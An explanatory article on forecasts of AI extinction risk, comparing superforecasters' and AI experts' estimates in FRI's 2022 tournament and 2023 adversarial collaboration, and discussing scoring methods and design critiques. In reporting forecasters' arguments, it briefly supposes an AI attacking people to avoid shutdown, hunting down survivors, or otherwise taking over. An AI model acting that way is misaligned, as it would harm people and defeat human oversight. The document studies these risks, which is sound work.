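# How superforecasters, economists and AI experts forecast AI risk, and why they disagree

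## Who was asked, and what the probabilities mean

Forecasts of AI risk are estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will kill much or all of humanity, usually by a fixed date such as 2100. People in the field call this probability "p(doom)". Severin Field's survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites two AI researchers as the extremes among individual researchers: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Since 2022, several research groups have asked panels of people with different kinds of training for their estimates, and in some studies have paid them to argue with each other.

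The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the first of these studies, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions, gave a median of 0.38%. Those medians come from 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with FRI. How much the difference means depends on who these people were and what exactly they were forecasting.

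### Where superforecasters come from

The idea of a superforecaster grew out of research on how poorly experts predict politics. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, spent about two decades collecting predictions from economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists about questions such as whether inflation would rise or war would break out in Korea. The Long Now Foundation (2007) counted 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts who drew on many methods and doubted themselves ("foxes") did better than those who applied one big idea everywhere ("hedgehogs"). A review by Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the experts easily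 beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates and did no better inside their own specialty than outside it, two details that popular accounts tend to omit.

Tetlock then helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournaments. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how the project worked. Thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. At the end of each year the project took the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. The superforecasters stayed accurate year after year, across hundreds of questions and a wide range of topics. This suggests skill, since people who had merely been lucky should have slid back towards the average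 the following year.

The time spans were short, though. A typical question, from September 2011, asked who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. A project that ranks its forecasters every year needs questions that resolve within months, whereas a question about 2100 won't resolve for more than seventy years.

Some of what made superforecasters accurate could plausibly carry over to AI risk. In the tournaments, how often people revised their forecasts was the strongest single behavioral predictor of accuracy, and superforecasters scored well on tests of willingness to look for evidence against their own beliefs. Hadshar adds that they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists. But part of their method fits the AI question badly. The project's training told forecasters to begin with reference classes, meaning sets of comparable past events, before considering the details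 of a case. Human extinction by a new technology has no obvious reference class, and the forecast depends largely on whether one chooses, for example, new technologies or extinct species. Karger, Rosenberg and Tetlock, who helped to run the 2022 tournament, concede in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that even skilled forecasters can do only so much with rare or unprecedented events.

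It is also not well established that superforecasters beat specialists. For *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, technicalities and Misha_Yagudin (2022) reviewed every study they could find for the consultancy Arb. They were 99% confident that good forecasters outperform the general public, and 95% confident that they outperform simple models. They found few studies comparing forecasters with experts, and most were weak. One widely repeated claim, that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, was based on a statistical aggregate of forecasts from a much larger pool of people, most of whom were not superforecasters. In the only study they found that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, which was unpublished, the forecasters did about 3% better. They also suspected, with 40% confidence, that expertise matters more in technical fields such as machine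 learning.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions settled so far was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-run risk.

### Domain experts and economists

Studies recruit domain experts for their knowledge of a subject, but the criteria differ from study to study. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the experts in the 2022 tournament as typically people who worked on the relevant risks in academic departments, research labs or think tanks. Someone could fit that description without ever having trained a model, and building language models for a living might not be enough to qualify.

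In his survey of AI experts, Field found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, the study of how advanced systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Studying the arguments may make people more worried, or people who already worry may be more likely to study them. Both explanations fit the finding equally well. Either way, the AI experts' figure of 3% depends partly on which experts were invited, and it comes from a small sample of 29 people.

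Economists are of interest because they study growth and technical change, and many forecasts of AI risk depend on a claim about growth. In a survey after the tournament, for example, FRI defined "transformative AI" as any scenario in which world output in one year is more than 15% above that of any earlier year. Economists are qualified to judge whether that can happen. Few of them, however, work on AI risk itself, and those who do may take their probabilities from elsewhere. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the faster growth that AI might bring. For the risk itself, the paper uses illustrative scenarios loosely tied to other people's estimates. One of them, named "Nothing Ever Changes", uses the superforecasters' 0.38%.

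### Extinction, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

In 2022, FRI asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, which it defined as a population below 5,000. Its threshold for a catastrophe was much lower: AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. With about eight billion people alive, that would mean about 800 million deaths, far more than in any war, but would leave more than seven billion survivors.

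The probabilities depend heavily on the threshold. The AI experts' median was 12% for catastrophe by 2100 and 3% for extinction, while the superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. Both groups therefore thought that most catastrophes would leave survivors. The gap between the groups is also smaller for catastrophe, a factor of under six compared with about eight for extinction. So the groups disagree about extinction partly because they disagree about whether a very bad event would kill everyone, including people in remote places.

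"Existential catastrophe" is a third outcome, and its meaning varies by author. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which includes extinction but also, for example, a permanent tyranny that kills nobody. In a 2023 study that brought skeptics and concerned experts together, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defined it more concretely as extinction, or a collapse of population or world output that lasts a million years. An event that killed a tenth of humanity and was followed by recovery would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. FRI reports medians from that study of 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics. These are probabilities of a different outcome from the one behind the 3% and 0.38% of 2022.

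The event and deadline in a forecast can change when others cite it. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes by 2120, with AI contributing ten percentage points. *The Economics of p(doom)* restates this as a one-in-six chance of human extinction by 2100, which is a narrower event with an earlier deadline.

### Scoring a forecast that nobody can check

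The IARPA tournaments graded forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Mellers and colleagues use the example of a forecaster who gives Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of staying in power in Syria to the end of 2016 and a 40% chance of losing it. The score is (1 − 0.60)² + (0 − 0.40)² = 0.32 if he stays and (0 − 0.60)² + (1 − 0.40)² = 0.72 if he loses power. Many authors keep only one of the two terms, which halves every score on a yes-or-no question without changing the rankings. Mellers and colleagues print totals of 0.16 and 0.36, which match that shorter form.

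The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule: forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. In the one-term form, the score this person should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the reported number. The second reaches its minimum of zero when *q* equals *p*, so a forecaster loses points by reporting a higher or lower number.

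None of this helps with forecasts of extinction by 2100, because nobody can wait that long to pay out a prize, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to collect it. Even learning the outcome tomorrow would do little to show who forecast better. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3% earns a one-term score of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% earns about 0.00001, both close to a perfect 0. The first forecaster gave survival a 97% probability and the second gave it 99.62%, so survival favors the second by a factor of only about 1.03. Separating the two by their records would take dozens or hundreds of comparable, independent questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as having slow feedback on accuracy and few good short-run proxies for the long-run outcome.

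Their substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize grows as the squared distance from that median shrinks. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and aim for the truth, they can best match its median by doing the same.

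Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other doesn't guarantee that they will try to be accurate. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win money only if their answers agree. All three could win by writing zero, by copying 100 million from a quick search, or by building a serious model and arriving at 500 million. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing their answer alone. The first two equilibria disappear if Bob and Charlie know that at least one player always does the full work, and if all three believe that full work leads everyone to the same number. Karger, Monrad and colleagues therefore insist on recruiting people with strong track records.

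Friends on opposite teams can also collude, and a forecaster who holds private information has reason to leave it out if the other side is unlikely to have it. Large teams reduce this second problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For AI risk, the most serious problem is suspected bias. To win the prize, a forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic should report their number rather than her own. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that proven forecasters have little reason to suspect each other of bias, but AI experts and superforecasters plainly think each other wrong about extinction.

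In FRI's 2022 design, participants gave their own forecasts for dates after 2030 and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The reciprocal score depended on those predictions. The headline figures of 3% and 0.38% are the participants' own forecasts. The prize gave people a reason to study the question, but it did not directly reward their own forecasts.

The main evidence on whether the method works is an experiment in the same 2021 paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for June 30, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, which were told that prizes would depend on Brier score, on closeness to a panel of superforecasters (the reciprocal group), or on a lottery. Median scores on the main measure, where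 lower is better, were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61) but clearly better than the lottery group. So the method can draw out honest effort over four weeks on quantities with plenty of public data, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does so for forecasts about 2100.

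### Medians and odds

The group figures in these studies are mostly medians, the middle answer when the answers are ranked. Forecasts of rare events are so lopsided that averages mislead. If five people answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 2% and 30%, the median is 0.4% and the mean is 6.5%, almost entirely because of the 30% answer. The median hides such high answers, so a group with a median of 0.38% may well include members who think extinction quite likely.

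Subtracting one small probability from another can understate how far apart they are. Forecasts of 3% and 0.38% differ by only 2.6 percentage points, but their odds differ by a factor of about eight. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 3% is odds of about 1 to 32 and 0.38% is about 1 to 262. Dividing one probability by the other gives nearly the same ratio when both are this small, but not when they are larger. For example, going from 50% to 90% multiplies the probability by 1.8 and the odds by nine.

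## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

In the summer of 2021 Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, applied for a grant to run a large forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Many people were citing Toby Ord's personal estimates of these risks from his recent book *The Precipice*, and Karger wanted to know whether other experts would give similar numbers. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he recalls finding little besides a quick survey taken at a conference and some policy reports that each gave one person's view. Authors also meant very different things by "AI risk", from AI annoying people to AI wiping them out. So Karger and his colleagues spent about six months writing definitions, including about three pages defining an existential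 catastrophe caused by AI.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and covered 59 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute published the main results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), along with a report of more than 750 pages. Karger and colleagues published a much shorter, peer-reviewed version in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025.

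### Who took part

Tetlock's team advertised for participants in the spring of 2022 with a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them see human extinction as an urgent problem. The team wanted people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It also welcomed applications from people who were unsure whether they qualified. Participants would earn $2,000 to $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy. Two analysts then sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled their disagreements.

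The tournament had 169 participants, evidently 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The overview of the AI results by Hadshar and FRI reverses these two numbers, but it also lists AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

About 30 of the 80 experts specialized in AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that only about ten were nuclear experts. The others mostly worked on biosecurity, climate or existential risk in general. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who had spent years in that movement had probably encountered the arguments for AI risk long before the tournament.

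### Four stages, and what the money rewarded

Participants first made their forecasts alone. The organizers then put them in online teams, made up of either superforecasters or experts, to discuss the questions and revise their forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes a third stage, in which the organizers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team and the debate started again. Towards the end, each team wrote a shared summary of its arguments, called a rationale, and read other teams' summaries before the final forecasts.

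Participants submitted their own forecasts throughout and did not have to agree on a team forecast, so the published medians summarize the forecasts of individuals who had heard the other side. The organizers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more.

The organizers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030 and used reciprocal scoring for later dates. They also gave prizes for good rationales, with bonuses for people who both persuaded others and predicted others' forecasts well. A bonus for persuasion alone might have rewarded good debaters with bad judgment. FRI wanted to test whether having both skills could be an early sign of a reliable long-range forecaster.

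Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, largely rejected the idea that superforecasters' estimates were low because of financial incentives. On this theory, they were used to earning money for accuracy and may have lowered their estimates because no one could be paid after an extinction. Most of the money depended on other things, and he thought few people would bother to adjust such small probabilities for a tiny gain.

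### What the groups forecast

The table gives medians for the year 2100, on the tournament's definitions of catastrophe and extinction.

| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Pathogens, engineered and natural | Superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
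| All causes | Superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% |
| All causes | Experts, all fields | 20% | 6% |

Participants answered separate questions about all-cause risk, so the all-cause forecasts are not sums of the rows above them. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger mistakenly recalled the AI extinction forecasts as 6% and 1%, which are the figures for extinction from all causes.

The organizers asked about pathogens only once, in a survey after the tournament, because FRI's funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information. The pathogen forecasts therefore did not go through the tournament's four stages. Each pathogen figure in the table is the sum of two medians, which may differ from the median of individual forecasters' totals. For catastrophe, FRI added the median of 0.8% for engineered pathogens to the median of 1% for natural ones.

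Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Alexander suggests this is because an AI could deliberately hunt down the survivors. Superforecasters also rated extinction by nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction by an engineered pathogen. Ord had ranked those two risks in the opposite order, but he was estimating existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. He put the risk at about 3.3% for engineered pathogens and 0.1% for nuclear war.

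FRI reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, measured in percentage points. For extinction, however, the ratios between their medians were similar: the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and more than seven times for nuclear war (0.55% against 0.074%). The comparison is fragile because there were only about ten nuclear experts, but it suggests that superforecasters may have been generally more doubtful than specialists that a disaster of any kind would kill everyone. Consistent with this, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons.

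The ratio between the AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of extinction from AI was smaller for later dates. For extinction by 2030, superforecasters gave a median of 0.0001% (one in a million) and AI experts gave 0.02% (one in 5,000), a factor of 200. For 2050 the medians were 0.03% and 1.1%, a factor of 37, and for 2100 the factor was eight. Superforecasters expected almost all of the danger to come late in the century. I would not rely heavily on the factor of 200, because few people can distinguish one in a million from one in 100,000 when they estimate a probability.

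Most of the experts did not specialize in AI. For the AI questions, FRI divided these non-specialists into general existential-risk experts, who study such threats as a whole, and "non-domain" experts, who specialized in another subject, such as nuclear policy. About 44 of these non-specialists forecast extinction by AI. FRI's overview of the AI results gives medians only for AI experts and superforecasters, but Astral Codex Ten gives the tournament's range for AI extinction as 0.3% to 5%. The AI experts' median was 3%, so the 5% presumably came from another group of experts, which would mean that at least some of the non-specialists were more worried about AI than the AI experts were.

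So few AI specialists answered the question on spending that FRI pooled the experts' forecasts. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the forecasts with figures from Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. About two-thirds of the pooled group in that comparison were AI or general existential-risk experts. The experts expected spending to grow by 5.7% to 19.5% a year, and the superforecasters expected 6.4% to 11%. The two groups' forecasts were much closer to each other than to Epoch's range of 34% to 91.4%.

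### Where the AI forecasts came from

FRI collected the main arguments from the teams' rationales. Many of the skeptical forecasters began by arguing that it would be hard to kill everyone. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that about ten thousand people, twice the threshold for extinction, belong to isolated tribes that need nothing from the outside world. Another team argued that an AI fighting its human rivals would have as little reason to hunt down villagers in Papua New Guinea as humans have to exterminate raccoons, which are no threat to them. Other forecasters expected the major military powers to attack a hostile AI while it was still trying to secure mines and factories. Some doubted that advanced AI would arrive at all, because earlier predictions of it had failed.

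The more worried forecasters replied that an AI could cause extinction without intending to. It might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet because its servers run hot. Isolation would not protect a tribe in the Sahara from either. They also thought an AI might attack people to avoid being shut down, and might invent weapons that nobody has yet imagined. One team argued that most researchers ten years earlier would have thought the abilities of recent systems such as PaLM, a Google language model, very unlikely by 2022.

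The argument about remote survivors explains less of the gap between the two groups than its prominence suggests. It applies only to extinction, so someone could accept it and still expect AI to kill 800 million people. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of how often the group expected a catastrophe to end in extinction, which is about 18% of the time for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. Those figures are fairly close, so most of the disagreement was about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

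The groups also differed little about AI progress over the following few years. The 2023 report, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, found little or no difference between their forecasts on three questions about how well AI would do on standard tests by 2030. Most participants expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever human workers can, by 2100.

After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to forecast again, assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. FRI concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate of AI risk if AGI comes. But the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, whereas the later question was about human extinction and didn't name a cause. The new medians of 1% and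 6% are the same as the two groups' earlier medians for extinction from all causes, so some of the rise may come from people answering a broader question. Even on FRI's reading, the AI experts' median was still six times the superforecasters' after both groups had assumed AGI.

Although the superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk, they still thought it should get more resources. When the organizers asked everyone how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Another question asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters answering this question put nuclear risk first and AI second. FRI's explanation is that they thought AI risk was underfunded at the time, even if it deserved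 less money overall than nuclear risk.

### How far the forecasts moved

FRI found that hardly any participants changed their minds, even among the most active, despite financial rewards for persuading others. In the 2025 article, Karger and colleagues write that four months of discussion did not materially move either side, which they attribute partly to people looking for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs.

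The AI experts and superforecasters moved slightly closer on AI risk during the discussion. Both groups lowered their estimates, but the experts lowered theirs by more. The debate seems to have lowered estimates in general more than it moved the two groups toward the middle.

Forecasts moved much more on some narrower questions. AI experts cut their forecast for the computing cost of the largest AI experiment from $10 billion to $180 million. One superforecaster raised his estimate of extinction from natural causes from 0.01% to 2% after another participant pointed out that an alien invasion might count and the organizers confirmed that it would.

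ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament closed, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. In May 2023, FRI asked a few of the forecasters whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and according to Astral Codex Ten, they mostly did not.

### People who predicted the others well

Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. This was true within both groups and for every source of risk. FRI compared the top fifth of each group with the group as a whole:

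| Median forecast for AI by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top-scoring superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (30 and 29) | 12% | 3% |
| Top-scoring AI experts (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

Among the participants who best predicted others' forecasts, the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on extinction shrinks from a factor of eight to less than three. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also better at judging the distant future, this is a reason to favor the lower numbers. FRI has some evidence that people with higher reciprocal scores are more accurate on short-range questions, but none yet for long-range ones. Only five AI experts are in the top-scoring group.

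Superforecasters may also have beaten the experts at this task because they already knew each other's views. Their advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters more accurately, and the two groups did equally well at predicting experts. As FRI points out, superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

The link within each group could come from people's common habit of assuming that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be. When most participants give low numbers, anyone who gives a high number and expects others to agree will score badly at predicting their forecasts, whether or not the high number is right. On the short-run questions settled so far, FRI found almost no such link with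 accuracy.

### Objections to the design

Alexander, who put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%, argued in Astral Codex Ten that many participants had never encountered the arguments for AI extinction before. He thought this might include some of the AI experts, who for all he knew worked on things like robot arms. He argued that even a clever person could not absorb the arguments in a couple of months of discussion with a dozen other questions to think about. He still took the result seriously, because both groups had given sensible answers where there was plenty of past data, as with climate, and he thought the disagreement was real. He lowered his own estimate to between 20% and 25%.

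Alexander quotes at length from an account of the debate by Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it a mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable.

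McCluskey mainly complained that the organizers had spread the discussion over too many questions. He would have concentrated on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. The time commitment supports his complaint. Three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks is 36 to 48 hours, or roughly three hours on each of 15 questions, including reading, writing and arguing.

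Other participants described similar problems in the comments under FRI's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on an initial forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. He never felt connected to any of his dozen or so teammates, most of whom had anonymous usernames. Another participant had often changed her mind in conversation but doubted that she ever had in a comment thread. She wished the teams could have talked by phone or video.

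Experts also dropped out at a higher rate, about 51% compared with 19% of superforecasters. Applying those rates to the starting numbers leaves about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters, so by the end superforecasters would typically have outnumbered experts in mixed teams by nearly two to one. One commenter under the announcement suspected that dropout had also changed what kind of expert remained. Superforecasters are used to tournaments, but academics who spend months debating existential risk with strangers are making an unusual choice and may be more open to unusual ideas in general. The commenter suggested testing this by giving participants personality tests and recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison.

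Another objection is that the way the question was asked may have inflated the forecasts. In a separate survey of the public, FRI found that people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when it asked for odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when it asked for percentages, though the examples shown with the question may have contributed to the difference. If the tournament's participants were even slightly prone to the same effect, their medians could be far too high. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the tournament did not test it.

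The organizers accept some of these criticisms. In an appendix to the 2023 report, they concede that the experts who signed up were not a representative sample of their fields. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the true answers could be higher or lower than the medians. He is less convinced that shallow debate explains the lack of agreement. In FRI's follow-up study, people spent 50 to 100 hours on AI risk alone and still barely converged, and he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have changed that. His reply addresses the complaint about time better than the one about expertise, because longer discussion would not add a machine learning researcher to a team without one.

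The Unjournal, an organization that commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the report in the summer of 2024. After the journal version came out, it asked Claude 4.5, an AI model, to compare the two versions with the reviewers' suggestions. The Unjournal described the results in a comment under FRI's announcement, cautioning that the reviewers or Claude might be mistaken and inviting the authors to respond. It said that some changes seemed to reflect the reviews, but that the journal version did not adopt several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical measures and inference. This request matters most for the smallest groups. A commenter noted that the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median on total extinction risk spans a factor of two, compared with a factor of five for general existential-risk experts. The interval could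 be wider for a median based on five top-scoring AI experts.

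## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between skeptics and concerned experts

After the 2022 tournament, critics suggested that its participants had debated AI too briefly, and with too few people who could make the case for worry. In April and May 2023, FRI ran a smaller follow-up on AI alone, as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together under neutral moderators to state each other's views and agree on what evidence would change them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) considered four possible explanations for the disagreement: the two sides might not have engaged with each other's arguments, or they might differ in what they expected by 2030, in what they expected in the longer run, or in their outlook on matters well beyond AI.

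*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a 17-page, peer-reviewed version of the 2024 report, published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. It has two new authors, and its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration instead of the "potential and pitfalls" in the 2024 subtitle. The 2024 report is several times longer and gives a fuller account.

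### Twenty-two people chosen for their opinions

FRI recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% and had stood out for their reasoning. For the concerned group, FRI looked for 11 people whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that paid for the study, then widened the search to other AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. However, one member of the concerned group started at 4%, and one skeptic started at 3%.

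Because FRI chose people by opinion, the size of the gap between the camps does not measure how far professions differ. A superforecaster who gave 10% could not have joined the skeptics, nor could an AI researcher who gave 0.1% have joined the concerned group. In the tournament, the medians of superforecasters and AI experts differed by a factor of eight. The two camps started this study 250-fold apart on a somewhat broader question, and much of that difference comes from recruiting at the extremes. The camps also overlapped in expertise, since two skeptics were domain experts and several concerned participants had strong public records of short-run forecasting. The study can still show whether people who disagree this strongly move closer when they work at it, and which facts they believe their disagreement depends on.

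The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. FRI defined collapse as a population below one million or yearly world output below $1 trillion.

The skeptics prepared by reading *The Most Important Century*, an essay series by Holden Karnofsky, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They tried to summarize each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The rest of the debate happened on an online forum, where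 moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative.

The participants and FRI came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 short forecasting questions, which took people about ten minutes each, and four longer ones, which took about an hour each. All but one of these questions concerned events by 2030.

FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most FRI would pay for, while the median concerned participant worked 31.

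### How far the forecasts moved

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Every concerned participant gave a higher figure than every skeptic, both at the start and at the end. The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell.

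The concerned group's odds were 333 times the skeptics' odds at the start and 208 times at the end. On a log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds, every doubling of the odds is a step of the same size. The gap on this scale fell by only about 8%, from 5.81 to 5.34 in natural logarithms. The skeptics accounted for almost two-fifths of that change, because moving from 0.10% to 0.12% raised their odds by a fifth. Percentage points are better for comparing how much danger each group expects, while log-odds are better for judging how much evidence it would take to bring the groups together.

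Much of the change in forecasts had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited how governments and society were responding to AI, at a time when GPT-4 had just come out and regulators had begun to react. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a pause in AI research had come to seem more feasible. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which their original model had left out. Of the other three, one had reconsidered how often species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to another kind of AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typo.

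FRI also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics. The ratio between these medians is much smaller than for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points is larger. As in the tournament, doubts that AI would kill the last survivors explain only part of the disagreement.

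### Whether the two sides understood each other

In a final survey, FRI asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group summarized the skeptics' case much as the skeptics did: many unprecedented things would all have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical, and people have controlled dangerous technologies before. The skeptics could likewise explain the concerned group's case that AI is improving fast, that past rates are a poor guide to something so new, that nobody knows how to align an AI's goals with human interests, and that competition makes developers careless.

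However, each side's summary left out an argument by the other side that mattered a good deal to the disagreement. The skeptics had argued that 2100 is too soon to expect AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s list of the concerned group's summaries has no separate entry for this argument, though a few individual answers come near it. A commenter under FRI's online summary noticed that the skeptics had missed the first item on the concerned group's list, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right.

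Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group. One skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied, and some people complained that the other side misunderstood them or had its facts wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe their case that poor engagement doesn't explain the disagreement as "moderate evidence" in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. The weaker description fits better. The skeptics read for weeks, questioned specialists and still ended near 0.1%, which answers the complaint that they had never heard the arguments properly. But the study tested the concerned group less thoroughly. Those participants had no comparable reading list, and they spent a median of 31 hours on the study, less than the 50 to 100 hours that Karger later recalled people spending. Rosenberg and colleagues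 also allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarize an argument, one that takes longer to reach.

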